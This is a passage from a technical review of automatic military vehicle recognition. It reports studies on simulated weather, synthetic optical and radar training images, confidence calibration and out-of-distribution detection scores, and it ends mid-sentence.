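Test ranges can't schedule fog, so most experiments use simulated weather. Simulation also lets an experimenter change one condition and keep everything else the same, whereas real snow changes the light, the ground and the traffic all at once. Hofmeijer and colleagues call synthetic data a probe for this reason.

*WiSE-OD* (2025) tested thermal detectors on FLIR-C, a set of infrared images with artificial corruptions. One detector scored 77.6 on clean images, 52.5 on out-of-focus ones, 33.9 with simulated frost, 28.1 with one kind of random noise and 7.9 with simulated snow. The study also blended two sets of network weights in different proportions. An equal blend scored highest on clean images, at 82.2, but none of the five settings tested scored above 14.6 with simulated snow.

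The snow result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in real snowfall. FLIR-C's corruptions have the same names as those in a well-known test suite for ordinary photographs, which simulates snow by brightening the picture and adding pale flakes and streaks. In a thermal image that shows warm objects as white, pale flakes would look warm. Real snow is cold, so if FLIR-C uses the same method, the detector failed on images that don't resemble real snowfall.

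Simulated fog can make the opposite mistake and be too easy. The usual method computes each pixel as

I = J × t + A × (1 − t),

where J is the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the transmittance. The clear image already contains the camera's noise, so the formula shrinks the noise along with the contrast. In real fog, the air weakens the light before the camera adds its noise. Take a contrast of 100 levels, noise of 2 levels and t = 0.05. In real fog the contrast is 5 and the noise still about 2. In the simulation the contrast is also 5, but the noise is only 0.1, or about 0.3 after rounding to whole grey levels. Such an image looks foggy to a person, but the software can recover far more from it. Adding fresh noise after the fog would largely fix this.

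The best recent comparison of simulated and real weather measures how well software notices bad images, which is a different question from how well it finds vehicles in them. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, added a monitor to several standard object detectors. Their method works like this:

1. Take clean photographs and degrade them with random combinations of effects such as blur, noise and compression.
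2. Train a small network, which uses the detector's internal features, to give similar outputs for different scenes with the same degradation, and different outputs for different degradations.
3. Average the outputs for clean images to get a reference point.
4. For each new image, calculate 1 − z·μ, where z is its output and μ the reference point, with z scaled to length 1. A larger value means a greater departure from clean conditions.
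5. Raise a warning above a threshold, which engineers set from clean images so that false warnings stay at an acceptable rate.

The researchers scored the monitor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen degraded image a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On photographs with simulated corruptions, the version built on the detector YOLOv10-m scored 88.6% at the mildest of five severity levels and 97.1% at the strongest. The best monitor based on a detector's own confidence scored 77.7% at the strongest level.

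The monitor did worse on real weather. On Seeing Through Fog, a collection of road scenes, it scored 68.9% for heavy snow, 77.4% for dense fog and 78.8% for heavy rain. The snow score means that in nearly one comparison in three, the monitor rated an image from heavy snow as cleaner than one from normal weather. Adding simulated weather to its training raised the three scores to 71.9%, 81.5% and 86.7%. Results varied a lot between collections. After the same training, the monitor scored 97.3% for dense fog on another collection, DSERT-RoLL.

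The simulated corruptions thus greatly overestimated performance on Seeing Through Fog, although simulated weather was useful for training. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the simulated tests used clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs, whereas the real ones compared different scenes, some of which may have had only moderately poor images. Becker and colleagues also did not test dust, smoke or military vehicles. A cleaner experiment would film the same vehicles at one site in clear air and in fog, simulate fog of the measured density on the clear footage, and check whether a detector's score drops by the same number of points in real and simulated fog.

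Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss some failures, because it responds to image quality and was not designed for new objects or surroundings. A tank under fresh snow on a clear day makes a sharp image, so the monitor might raise no warning even though the snow has covered everything the detector relies on. The monitor can also raise a warning about a grainy image that still shows the tank well enough to detect.

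*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (November 2026) tries to close this gap by grouping conditions by their effect on a particular detector instead of how they look. Light fog and slight blur would fall in the same group if both made the detector miss the same share of objects at a given confidence threshold. This grouping is closer to what a commander needs to know, which is whether the detector still works in today's conditions.

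### Radar in bad weather

Synthetic aperture radar avoids many of these problems. Waves of about 3 centimetres pass through fog, smoke and dust, and radar has no thermal crossover. Shorter radar waves are less dependable. The Department of Defense handbook warns that fog, rain and snow all impair millimetre-wave sensors at 35 and 94 gigahertz, including those that guide missiles on final approach. By the fourth-power rule, a raindrop scatters about 180 times as strongly at 35 gigahertz as at the 9.6 gigahertz of a typical X-band imaging radar, since (35/9.6)⁴ is about 180. The rule is rough for large drops, but the difference is large enough that "all-weather" describes the X-band radar much better than the missile seeker.

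Radar can still produce an unfamiliar image in bad weather, because water changes how the ground reflects. For a wave that strikes a smooth surface head-on, the reflected share of the power is

[(√ε − 1)/(√ε + 1)]²,

where ε is the relative permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field. With ε at about 3 for dry soil and 15 for wet soil, the share rises from 7% to 35%, an increase of almost 7 decibels. A real radar looks at rough ground from an angle, often through grass, so the change will usually be smaller. It need not be large to matter, since a change of only 3 decibels in relative brightness was enough to confuse some of the networks that Peng and colleagues had trained to ignore the ground.

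Snow can make the ground look brighter or darker on radar. Shallow, dry snow is nearly transparent to X-band radar, so the ground beneath it still dominates the image. Wet snow absorbs much of the signal and often looks dark. A snowy field that thaws at noon and refreezes at night can therefore look different on radar within a day while looking equally white to a pilot. Wet snow on a tank can also weaken the bright reflections from its corners and plates.

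Leaves and twigs are about the size of an X-band wavelength, so they scatter X-band radar strongly. A summer canopy may hide a tank from the radar, and the same wood gives a different background in winter. In Liu and colleagues' scene-change test, ConvNeXt may have failed in woodland because the vehicles were hidden or because the surroundings were unfamiliar. Its high score on the random split doesn't show which, because the training and test sets contained near-identical views. Training on one wood and testing on another would show how much of the lost performance better training could recover.

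## Training on synthetic images

Engineers who can't photograph an enemy tank in snow, in fog or from directly above can generate the images on a computer. Synthetic images are cheap, and the software that makes them can usually label them too. But a network trained on them tends to lose accuracy on real images, another effect of distribution shift, which engineers call the synthetic-to-real gap.

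### Three ways to make an image

In rendering, the method used in computer games, an artist builds a 3D model of the vehicle, and a program places it in a scene, chooses a camera position and calculates the light that would reach the camera. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) describes how TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, does this with the free program Blender. The program varies the viewpoint, the distance, and the vehicle's rotation, surface textures and equipment. Because it placed the vehicle, it can also output the exact bounding box and class name.

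Radar simulation starts from a similar model, often called a CAD (computer-aided design) model, whose surface consists of small flat facets. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, describe the method used by Salsa, a French simulator:

1. Give each facet a material and stand the vehicle on simulated ground.
2. Send out a dense grid of rays from the radar's direction and follow them as they bounce between the facets and the ground.
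3. At the last facet that each ray hits, calculate the wave that returns to the radar.
4. Add up the returning waves in a grid of pixels. This gives an ideal image with no noise and perfectly sharp points.
5. Blur the image and add noise to match a particular radar.

Reflected radar waves can reinforce or cancel one another, so small errors in the target's 3D model matter. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, moving a plate 8 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by about half a wavelength, which turns a crest into a trough. A slightly misplaced hatch can therefore make a bright point disappear from the image.

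Salsa simulated 21,600 images of ten vehicle types, at three depression angles and every half degree around each vehicle. This took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Salsa is fast partly because it uses one antenna position per image, while a real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along its flight path. Salsa therefore leaves out some effects of the sensor's movement, such as shadows that shift while the radar collects the image.

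The third method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text description. General-purpose diffusion models have trained on few military images. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, such a model can produce a generic armed reconnaissance vehicle but doesn't know the details of particular types. They therefore adapted a model called FLUX.1 to each vehicle type separately:

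1. Collect 8 or 24 photographs of the type and have a vision-language model write a caption for each.
2. Tune FLUX.1 on these pairs of photographs and captions.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4, write new captions with different scenes and weather.
4. Generate 150 images from the new captions.
5. Run a general object detector with the prompt "military vehicle" to draw the box. The class name is already known, because each tuned model makes only one type.

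Eight photographs are far too few to retrain a network of this size, so the tuning method, LoRA, keeps the original weights W fixed and adds a learned correction, BA, the product of two narrow matrices. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With a width of 32, the setting used here, B and A together contain 192,000, about 2% as many.

### TNO's experiment with 15 vehicle types

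Fokkinga and colleagues collected 959 photographs from the web, showing 15 types of vehicle that included the Leopard and T-90 tanks, the BTR-80 armoured personnel carrier and two military trucks. For each type, they used up to 24 photographs for training and 10 for choosing the best version of each trained network. They used the remaining 449 photographs for testing. Their detector was RF-DETR, already trained on large collections of ordinary photographs. Each synthetic set had 150 images per type. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) with a minimum overlap of 0.5 between predicted and true boxes, averaged over three training runs.

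| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Diffusion only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and diffusion | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, diffusion and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Rendered images were a poor substitute for photographs. A detector trained on 2,250 rendered images scored 26.6, while one trained on only 120 photographs scored 62.9. Rendered images worked much better as a supplement, raising the score by 14.9 points when added to 8 photographs per type and by 4.8 points when added to 24. Adding 16 more photographs per type to the original 8 would have raised the score by 20.2 points, so more photographs are the better choice when an army can get them.

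When the detector trained only on synthetic images, diffusion images worked better than rendered ones, partly because the diffusion models had already learned from real photographs. When the detector also trained on those photographs, rendered images helped more, probably because they added more new information. A 3D model includes the back of a vehicle even if all eight photographs show the front.

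The diffusion models also tended to show the vehicle from the front or slightly to one side, whatever viewpoint the caption specified. Fokkinga and colleagues corrected this with ControlNet, an addition that makes the generated image follow a line drawing. They extracted the outlines of vehicles from the rendered images, and the diffusion model filled in the surfaces and surroundings.

With 8 photographs per type, these guided images raised the score for real and diffusion images from 70.9 to 76.0, and for all three sources from 79.1 to 82.7. That is almost as good as training on 24 photographs alone. With 24 photographs, the gains were only 2.3 and 0.9 points, and a detector trained on guided images alone did slightly worse than before. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that FLUX's tendency to generate close frontal views happened to match the test photographs. That tendency would not help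 a detector on a drone looking down at a road.

The test was easier than combat in other ways. Most of the photographs were close-ups, so finding the vehicle was easy and most of the improvement was in identifying it. Fokkinga and colleagues expect that small or distant vehicles, which are more relevant to military use, could expose faults in the synthetic images that did no harm here, such as a sharp vehicle that blends badly into a softer background. The real training images also came from the same web search as the test images, which probably made them more useful. A few photographs of Leopard tanks at public displays may be less help in recognizing one in a tree line.

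The experiment also needed more real data than the label "8 real photographs" suggests. The researchers used another 10 labelled photographs of each type to choose the best version of every detector, even those trained only on synthetic images. An army with only eight photographs of a new vehicle would have to use some of them to choose a version, or choose without separate photographs.

### Simulated radar images

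The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the best-known test of simulated radar images, SAMPLE, in 2019. It pairs real images from MSTAR with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. Its makers tried to remove every avoidable difference between each pair. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* reports that they adjusted the CAD models to match photographs taken during the original flights, down to the positions of doors and small hatches. A network trained on the simulated images still did much worse on the real ones.

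Researchers soon improved on this. In *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled* (2019), Scarnati and Lewis reduced the speckle in both simulated and real images and transferred clutter between them, which helped when no real images were available for training. *Augmenting Simulations for SAR ATR Neural Network Training* (2020) reports 89.6% accuracy when 1% of the training images were real, and over 95% when the simulated ones were altered to imitate real measurements. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained on simulated images alone and reached almost 95% by combining several existing methods for making networks generalize.

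These older results are too optimistic for military use. The public part of SAMPLE covers only 70 degrees of the full circle around each vehicle, and each simulated image shows the same individual vehicle as the real one. An army simulating an enemy tank can't check which hatches will be open. SAMPLE's makers also shifted the real images so that the vehicles were centred exactly as in the simulated ones, as Camus and colleagues pointed out in 2022. When Camus's team made the conditions slightly less favourable, accuracy fell from about 95% to 66%. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, later extended the dataset with the rest of the public MSTAR images and tests that include vehicles from outside the training classes.

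The French team's newer experiments are closer to what an army would face. In 2025, Camus and colleagues used one unadjusted 3D model from the internet for each vehicle type and tested on all 3,203 real images, which show the vehicles from all sides. Networks trained on images from an older simulator, MOCEM, scored 80.6%, those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4%, and those trained on both scored 87.9%. MOCEM finds a few standard shapes in the 3D model, such as plates and corners, and calculates the echo of each from a formula, while Salsa traces the paths of rays. The two simulators make different errors, which may be why the combination did best.

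Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%, so the gap appears to be around 11 points. But those networks can use the grass that the training and test images share, and they train on many of the vehicles they are tested on. A network trained on simulated images has neither advantage. The 2025 networks recognised 76.1% of T-72s without having trained on a real one, while the team's 2022 network trained on one real T-72 and recognised a different one 71.6% of the time. The 2025 networks also used a better training method, so the comparison doesn't show that simulated images are better than real ones. It does suggest that the 99% score overstates how well training on real images prepares a network to recognise an unfamiliar tank.

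The team reports similar results on another set of real images, which showed different vehicles and came from a different radar. The people who trained the networks had never seen these images. This is reassuring, because repeated work on MSTAR makes it easy to choose settings that happen to suit it. However, the team gives no figures for the second test.

### What causes the gap

Part of the gap comes from the sensor. If simulated images contain too little noise, a network can learn to rely on faint details that a real camera would lose. The problem can be worse with unusual sensors. *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (Tan, Kumar B N and Chakravarthi, 2025) studied event cameras, in which each pixel reports a change in brightness as soon as it happens. The driving simulator CARLA imitates this much more coarsely, by comparing successive video frames. On a mixture of real and simulated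 test data, a traffic detector trained only on CARLA's output scored 4.3 mAP, compared with 15.7 for one whose training data was 86% real. But on a validation set with nearly the same mixture, the CARLA-only detector scored 18.3 and the other 12.2, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the gap.

Texture is another cause. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail, each with a strength and a position. Hofmeijer and colleagues at TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) reported in a 2026 review that synthetic images vary less than real ones in the strength of their fine detail, probably because their textures are simpler. A method called PASTA randomly changes the strengths of the patterns during training but keeps their positions, so the objects keep their shapes. This significantly improved detection in real images.

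Simulated scenes are also too clean and uniform. SAMPLE's makers say they left out details such as rocks, plants, changes in soil, and the dents and dirt on real vehicles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the simulated ground in SAMPLE has the same texture throughout, so its speckle and brightness differ noticeably from real ground.

The most troublesome cause may be artefacts that identify a class. When every training image of a vehicle type comes from one 3D model, any mistake in that model appears in every image. A classifier can then learn to recognise the vehicle by the mistake, just as it can learn to recognise a tank by the gravel under it. For example, the false echoes from the misplaced spoilers on the BTR-60 model identify that vehicle in training, but they are absent from images of real BTR-60s.

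Diffusion images could have a similar fault, because TNO tuned a separate model for each vehicle type. If the Boxer model usually produces slightly softer backgrounds than the Fennek model, a detector could learn to tell the vehicles apart by background blur. Fokkinga and colleagues did not test for this, but they could by covering the vehicles in the generated images and checking whether a network can still identify them, as Shaya did with radar images.

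### Variety and realism

One way to reduce the difference between synthetic and real images is to make the synthetic ones more realistic. Another approach, domain randomisation, varies the lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that real scenes are likely to fall within the range, even if many of the synthetic images look absurd. Hofmeijer and colleagues found several studies in which more variety improved performance on real images more than greater realism did.

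The French team randomises its radar images while the network trains. Each time an image comes up, the program draws a new resolution, clutter pattern, noise level and vehicle position. Over 300 passes through 21,600 images, the network therefore processes about 6.5 million different versions. The program also makes each image deliberately harder, by changing its pixels in the direction that most increases the loss:

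x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓℓ),

where x is the image, ∇ₓℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and ε is a small step. This is the calculation an attacker would use to fool the network. During training, it discourages the network from relying on fragile details.

In the team's 2026 experiments, making the radar simulation more precise improved accuracy only up to a point. Each ray in Salsa represents a small square of the incoming wave. Enlarging the squares from 1 millimetre to 1 centimetre on a side cut the simulation time from seven hours to seven minutes, and accuracy on real images stayed at 85%. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with 10-centimetre squares and to 41.6% with squares of about 32 centimetres.

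Leaving out the ground lowered scores more. A vehicle's side and the ground beneath it form a corner, which sends back a strong echo. Networks trained on images without these echoes scored 77.9%. Simulating the echoes with perfectly flat ground raised the score only to 79.4%, probably because flat ground makes the corner too perfect and its echo too strong in certain directions. With rough ground, the score was between 82.3% and 86.4%, depending on the kind of roughness.

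The team then mixed nine kinds of rough ground in one training set and scored 86.5%, or 87% when it combined five networks by voting. The mix did no better than the best single kind of ground, but using it didn't require knowing in advance which kind was best. An army simulating vehicles on enemy territory won't know that.

In TNO's tests, the diffusion images looked more realistic than the rendered ones, but with 8 real photographs per vehicle type they gave a score 6.9 points lower. The difference shrank to 1.8 points when the diffusion images followed outlines taken from the rendered images, and so showed the vehicles from the same range of viewpoints. Most of the rendered images' advantage therefore seems to have come from their shapes and range of viewpoints.

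The rule that variety matters more than realism is useful for deciding what to work on over the next month. Realism still matters, because no amount of variety in lighting would have replaced the missing echoes from the ground.

### Why a few real images help so much

In TNO's experiment, adding 8 real photographs per type to the rendered images raised the score from 26.6 to 77.8. This 51-point gain is less surprising given that the photographs alone gave 62.9. RF-DETR had already learned a lot about real photographs before the experiment, so it needed only a few examples to label each type correctly. Still, combining the two kinds of image worked much better than using either alone, and nobody has fully explained why.

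Hofmeijer and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Real images may stop the detector relying on shortcuts, since a detector that recognises a BTR by a flaw in the vehicle's 3D model will misidentify real BTRs and have to learn another cue. Real images may also correct for errors in how the simulator represents the sensor or the scene. A study that the review cites found that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into objects. If so, a few photographs could be enough to change how the detector combines features it has already learned from synthetic images.

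To separate some of these explanations, researchers could add real photographs of ten vehicle types to a synthetic training set and measure whether the detector improves on the other five. If it does, it is learning from the photographs how real images look in general. If it does not, the benefit is specific to each vehicle, and an army would need photographs of every type it wanted to recognise.

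The evidence from radar is less encouraging. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR* (2024), Parks, Gauch and colleagues tried two straightforward ways of using a limited number of real images to transfer what a network had learned from synthetic ones, but neither worked. The French team argued in 2025 that real images are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished network than for training. The radar networks also lacked RF-DETR's main advantage, because no collection of radar images is as large and varied as the photographs on the web.

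An army with only eight images of a new vehicle has to choose how many to use for training and how many for testing. If it tests on all eight and the network gets every one right, the true error rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, even if the images are independent. If it trains on all eight, it has none left for testing. In TNO's results, eight photographs helped training a great deal, so training on most of them seems sensible for cameras, provided that nobody then claims to have measured the network's accuracy.

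### What the simulator's makers didn't think of

A simulator produces images from a list of settings, such as viewing angle, ground, lighting and equipment. If z stands for one combination of settings, the probability of producing an image x is

p_sim(x) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(z).

Broadening p(z) adds variety only in the settings the program lists. In 2021, few engineers would have listed a turtle shell, and a program without that setting could have produced a billion images of T-72s without showing a turtle tank. The French team's list of settings is still short, and the team's plans for future work include turning turrets, removable fuel tanks and nearby trees.

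Supporters of domain randomisation can reply that a network doesn't need an example of every possible change. If enough features vary during training, the network has to rely on whatever stays the same, which may also help it handle changes that nobody planned. In 2025, for example, the French team randomly deleted some of the brightest points from its simulated vehicles. A network trained this way can't depend on one bright corner of the turret, so it should cope better when a cage hides that corner, even though nobody intended the deletions to represent a cage.

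The MSTAR results give this reply some support. The real vehicles had dents, dirt and equipment that the downloaded models lacked, and the networks still correctly identified 87% of them. But these were ordinary vehicles in good condition. Deleting a few bright points from training images does little to prepare a network for a turtle shell, which hides nearly everything that stayed the same in training.

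The team's robustness test doesn't settle whether the networks can handle conditions missing from their training images. It used nine simulated test sets, each with a different kind of ground. Networks trained on one kind of ground lost an average of 3.7 points when tested on another, while networks trained on all nine averaged 93.6%. The test surfaces were new, but they were of the same nine kinds as the training surfaces, so the networks trained on all nine were never tested on an unfamiliar kind of ground. Training on eight kinds and testing on the ninth would be a better test. It would be better still to leave out something less similar, such as all added armour, and then measure accuracy on vehicles with cages.

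Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wider coverage doesn't guarantee a robust detector, because nobody can reliably anticipate which variations it will meet. Some real variation may be impossible to predict, so the gap may never close completely. They want researchers to study how a shift alters a detector's internal features, rather than only add realism or variety. This research is reasonable, but it gives little help to an army that has to field a detector next year.

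An army that trains on synthetic images can react quickly to changes in how tanks look. Once the first photograph of a turtle tank appears, an artist can add a shell to the 3D model, the Salsa simulator can produce thousands of images in minutes, and training takes a few hours. Makers of simulators don't have to foresee every change if they can respond before it becomes common, but the software may miss several of the tanks before the first photograph arrives.

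### Synthetic images as tests

Synthetic images can also test networks trained on real ones. As with simulated weather, the tester can change one thing at a time. If a simulator produces the same tank with and without a cage, any difference in the network's output must come from the simulated cage. Hofmeijer and colleagues write that researchers use synthetic images for testing much less than for training.

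A real cage may not have the same effect as a simulated one, depending on the simulator. A simulator with only flat ground can't show any effect of rough ground. One that draws a cage with perfect right angles can exaggerate the cage's effect, because those angles return far too strong an echo. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work suggesting that simulated tests can reproduce many of the trends found in real ones, but they warn that the conclusions depend on the quality of the simulation.

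In the French experiments, the networks averaged 93.6% on nine simulated test sets but scored about 87% on the real MSTAR test images, so the simulated tests underestimated the error rate by about half. This happened even though the simulated sets copied the viewing angles of the real images and the researchers had made them harder to imitate the gap between simulated and real images. A simulated score is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy in the field, though it may still show which of two networks performs better on rough ground.

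Using the same simulator for training and testing makes the problem worse. If the BTR-60 model has spoilers in the wrong place, the error appears in both the training and test images, so the network scores well for recognising a vehicle that doesn't exist. Testers can reduce this risk by testing with a different simulator and a 3D model from a different artist. They should also compare the simulator's predictions with any available real images. If the simulator correctly predicts how much accuracy falls when side skirts are added to a real T-72, its prediction for a cage is more credible, although a cage is a much larger change.

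## Whether confidence scores reveal unfamiliar inputs

No set of photographs or simulated images covers every vehicle that will turn up in a war, so it would help if recognition software could flag images unlike its training data for an analyst to check. The software's confidence score can be a poor warning. Simpson's missile-finding program was right about 25% of the time but confident that it was right 90% of the time. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images flag nearly everything that looks nothing like a military vehicle, but they are much less reliable on new vehicles that resemble known ones.

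### High confidence in an unknown object

The softmax compares the known classes only with one another. With two classes, the confidence in the winner depends only on d, the gap between the two raw scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 2 between the two scores gives 88% confidence and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, whatever object is in the image. If a bulldozer's tracks and flat plates raise the score for "tank" 6 points above the score for "truck", the operator sees "tank" at 99.8%. That percentage measures how much better the image fits "tank" than "truck", not how well it fits "tank".

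Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that confidence can grow as inputs move away from the training data. Their result covers networks built with ReLU, a very common function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the pixels. If an image x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the raw score of class k is α(w_k·x) + b_k, where w_k and b_k are fixed, so the gap between two classes keeps widening as α grows. For almost any starting image, the confidence in one class approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, for example, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.8% at α = 12.

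The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks forces confidence down as images get stranger. But it concerns inputs extremely far from the training data, such as images with pixels a thousand times brighter than a camera can record, so it doesn't establish that a network will be 99% confident about a tank under a metal shell.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar images

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of how far it departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the answers on a labelled test set into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, and average the gaps:

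ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. In an invented test with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 × 0.2 = 1 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 7 percentage points. If the two numbers from Simpson's test were an average confidence and an accuracy, the ECE in that test was at least 65 points.

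A network's confidence scores can have a low ECE without helping anyone decide which answers to check. If half the test images show tanks and half show trucks, a network that labels every image "tank" with 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its right and wrong answers get the same score.

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax:

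confidence in class i = exp(oᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/T)

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images held out from training. A value above 1 lowers the confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers don't change.

With raw scores of 4.0 for tank, 2.0 for infantry fighting vehicle and 0.5 for truck, dividing by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "tank" from 86% to 65%. The unknown howitzer's three raw scores were each 3 lower, but the confidence that it is a tank also drops from 86% to 65%. The adjustment corrects the average confidence on familiar vehicles but still leaves the howitzer with the same confidence score as the tank.

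A familiar vehicle in new conditions can need a different temperature. With two classes, a raw gap of 2.2 gives 90% confidence. Suppose that 90% is accurate in summer, but in snow only 60% of the answers with that gap are right. A confidence of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.405, so the right temperature in snow is 2.2/0.405, or about 5.4. To find that value, the engineers would need labelled images taken in snow, which they lack when the snow first falls.

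In a large 2019 comparison of methods, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested whether confidence scores stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling kept confidence close to accuracy on test images similar to the training images, but the gap widened as the researchers corrupted the images more strongly. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks kept the gap smaller on corrupted images.

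### How to measure a warning

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image unlike the training data. An OOD detector gives each image x a score u(x), with larger values for less familiar images, and flags every image whose score is above a threshold.

The most common measure of such a detector is the AUROC, which Becker and colleagues used for their bad-weather monitor. It is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar image, in which the unfamiliar image scores higher. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

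An analyst has to work with one threshold, so papers also report a false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Engineers lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags. Some papers define FPR95 differently. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The AUROC is the same under both definitions, which makes it safer for comparing results across papers.

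### Scores for unfamiliar images

The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax confidence:

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

Flagging inputs with low confidence scores requires no extra computation, but it works only if the network spreads its scores across classes when it processes an unfamiliar object. This method misses the howitzer, which gets the same 86% confidence score as the tank.

The energy score keeps something that the softmax throws away, the overall size of the raw scores:

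u(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(o_k/T)

With T = 1, the tank's raw scores give −4.15 and the howitzer's give −1.15, so a threshold of −2 would flag the howitzer and pass the tank. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) uses the same score to find unknown kinds of plankton. The score relies on unfamiliar objects producing low raw scores. But a howitzer with a gun like a tank's may produce high ones, and by Hein's theorem, raw scores can grow without limit far from the training data.

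Distance scores ignore the final answer and use the network's features, z. Engineers average the features of each known class to get a prototype μ_c, then measure how far a new image is from the nearest prototype. The Mahalanobis version takes account of how much the features normally vary:

u(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features of known images spread around their prototypes. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 within a class and another, independent of it, by 0.1. An image 2 away from the prototype in the first feature scores (2/1)² = 4. An image only 0.5 away in the second scores (0.5/0.1)² = 25, because known images almost never differ that much there.

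Distance scores work only if new objects have features unlike those of the known classes. But training keeps only the features that separate known classes. A network that has learned to tell tanks from trucks by their tracks may have no feature for the shape of a turret, in which case a tracked howitzer would have features close to those of a tank.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares these scores on ordinary photographs. The table gives the AUROC for three of the paper's five sets of unfamiliar images and the average over all five.

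| Score | SSB-hard (objects similar to known classes) | iNaturalist (nature photographs) | Textures | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax confidence | 72.1% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 72.9% | 90.5% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.5% | 63.7% | 89.8% | 66.7% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four methods on textures but slightly worse than guessing on objects similar to the known classes. An engineer who tested only on textures would have chosen it. The energy score did no better than plain softmax confidence on the similar objects.

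More elaborate scores have not solved this. *TriScore* (2026) combines the energy score with two other checks. In tests on small photographs, with some classes withheld from training, it averaged 83.5%, below the 84.9% for a simple measure of distance to nearby training images.

Ensembles take a different approach. Engineers train M networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their answers disagree:

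u(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p⁽ᵐ⁾), with H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p⁽ᵐ⁾ holds the confidences of network m and p̄ is their average. H is the entropy, which is large when confidence is spread evenly over the classes. If one network gives 90% to "tank" and another gives 90% to "truck", the average is 50% for each and the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both networks give 50% to each class, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because the networks agree that the image is ambiguous.

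An experiment at the US Navy and the Air Force Research Laboratory suggests that disagreement between networks could help reveal unfamiliar inputs. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks of the same design on the same simulated radar images of ten military vehicles. The networks' accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% on new images of the kind used in training, but from 10.5% to 95.6% on real images with the radar looking down at about 30 degrees, instead of 17 or less. Networks that differ this much in accuracy must often give different answers to the same image. However, the researchers did not test an ensemble, and the 30-degree set had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

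Ensembles depend on their networks making different mistakes. If every training image of a tank shows gravel, all five networks may learn to identify tanks by the gravel, and they will all classify a truck on gravel as a tank. Five networks also need about five times the computing power of one, which is a lot for the small computer in a drone.

The last approach, outlier exposure, adds unfamiliar images to the training. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, the network learns to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes whenever it receives one of these outliers. It minimizes

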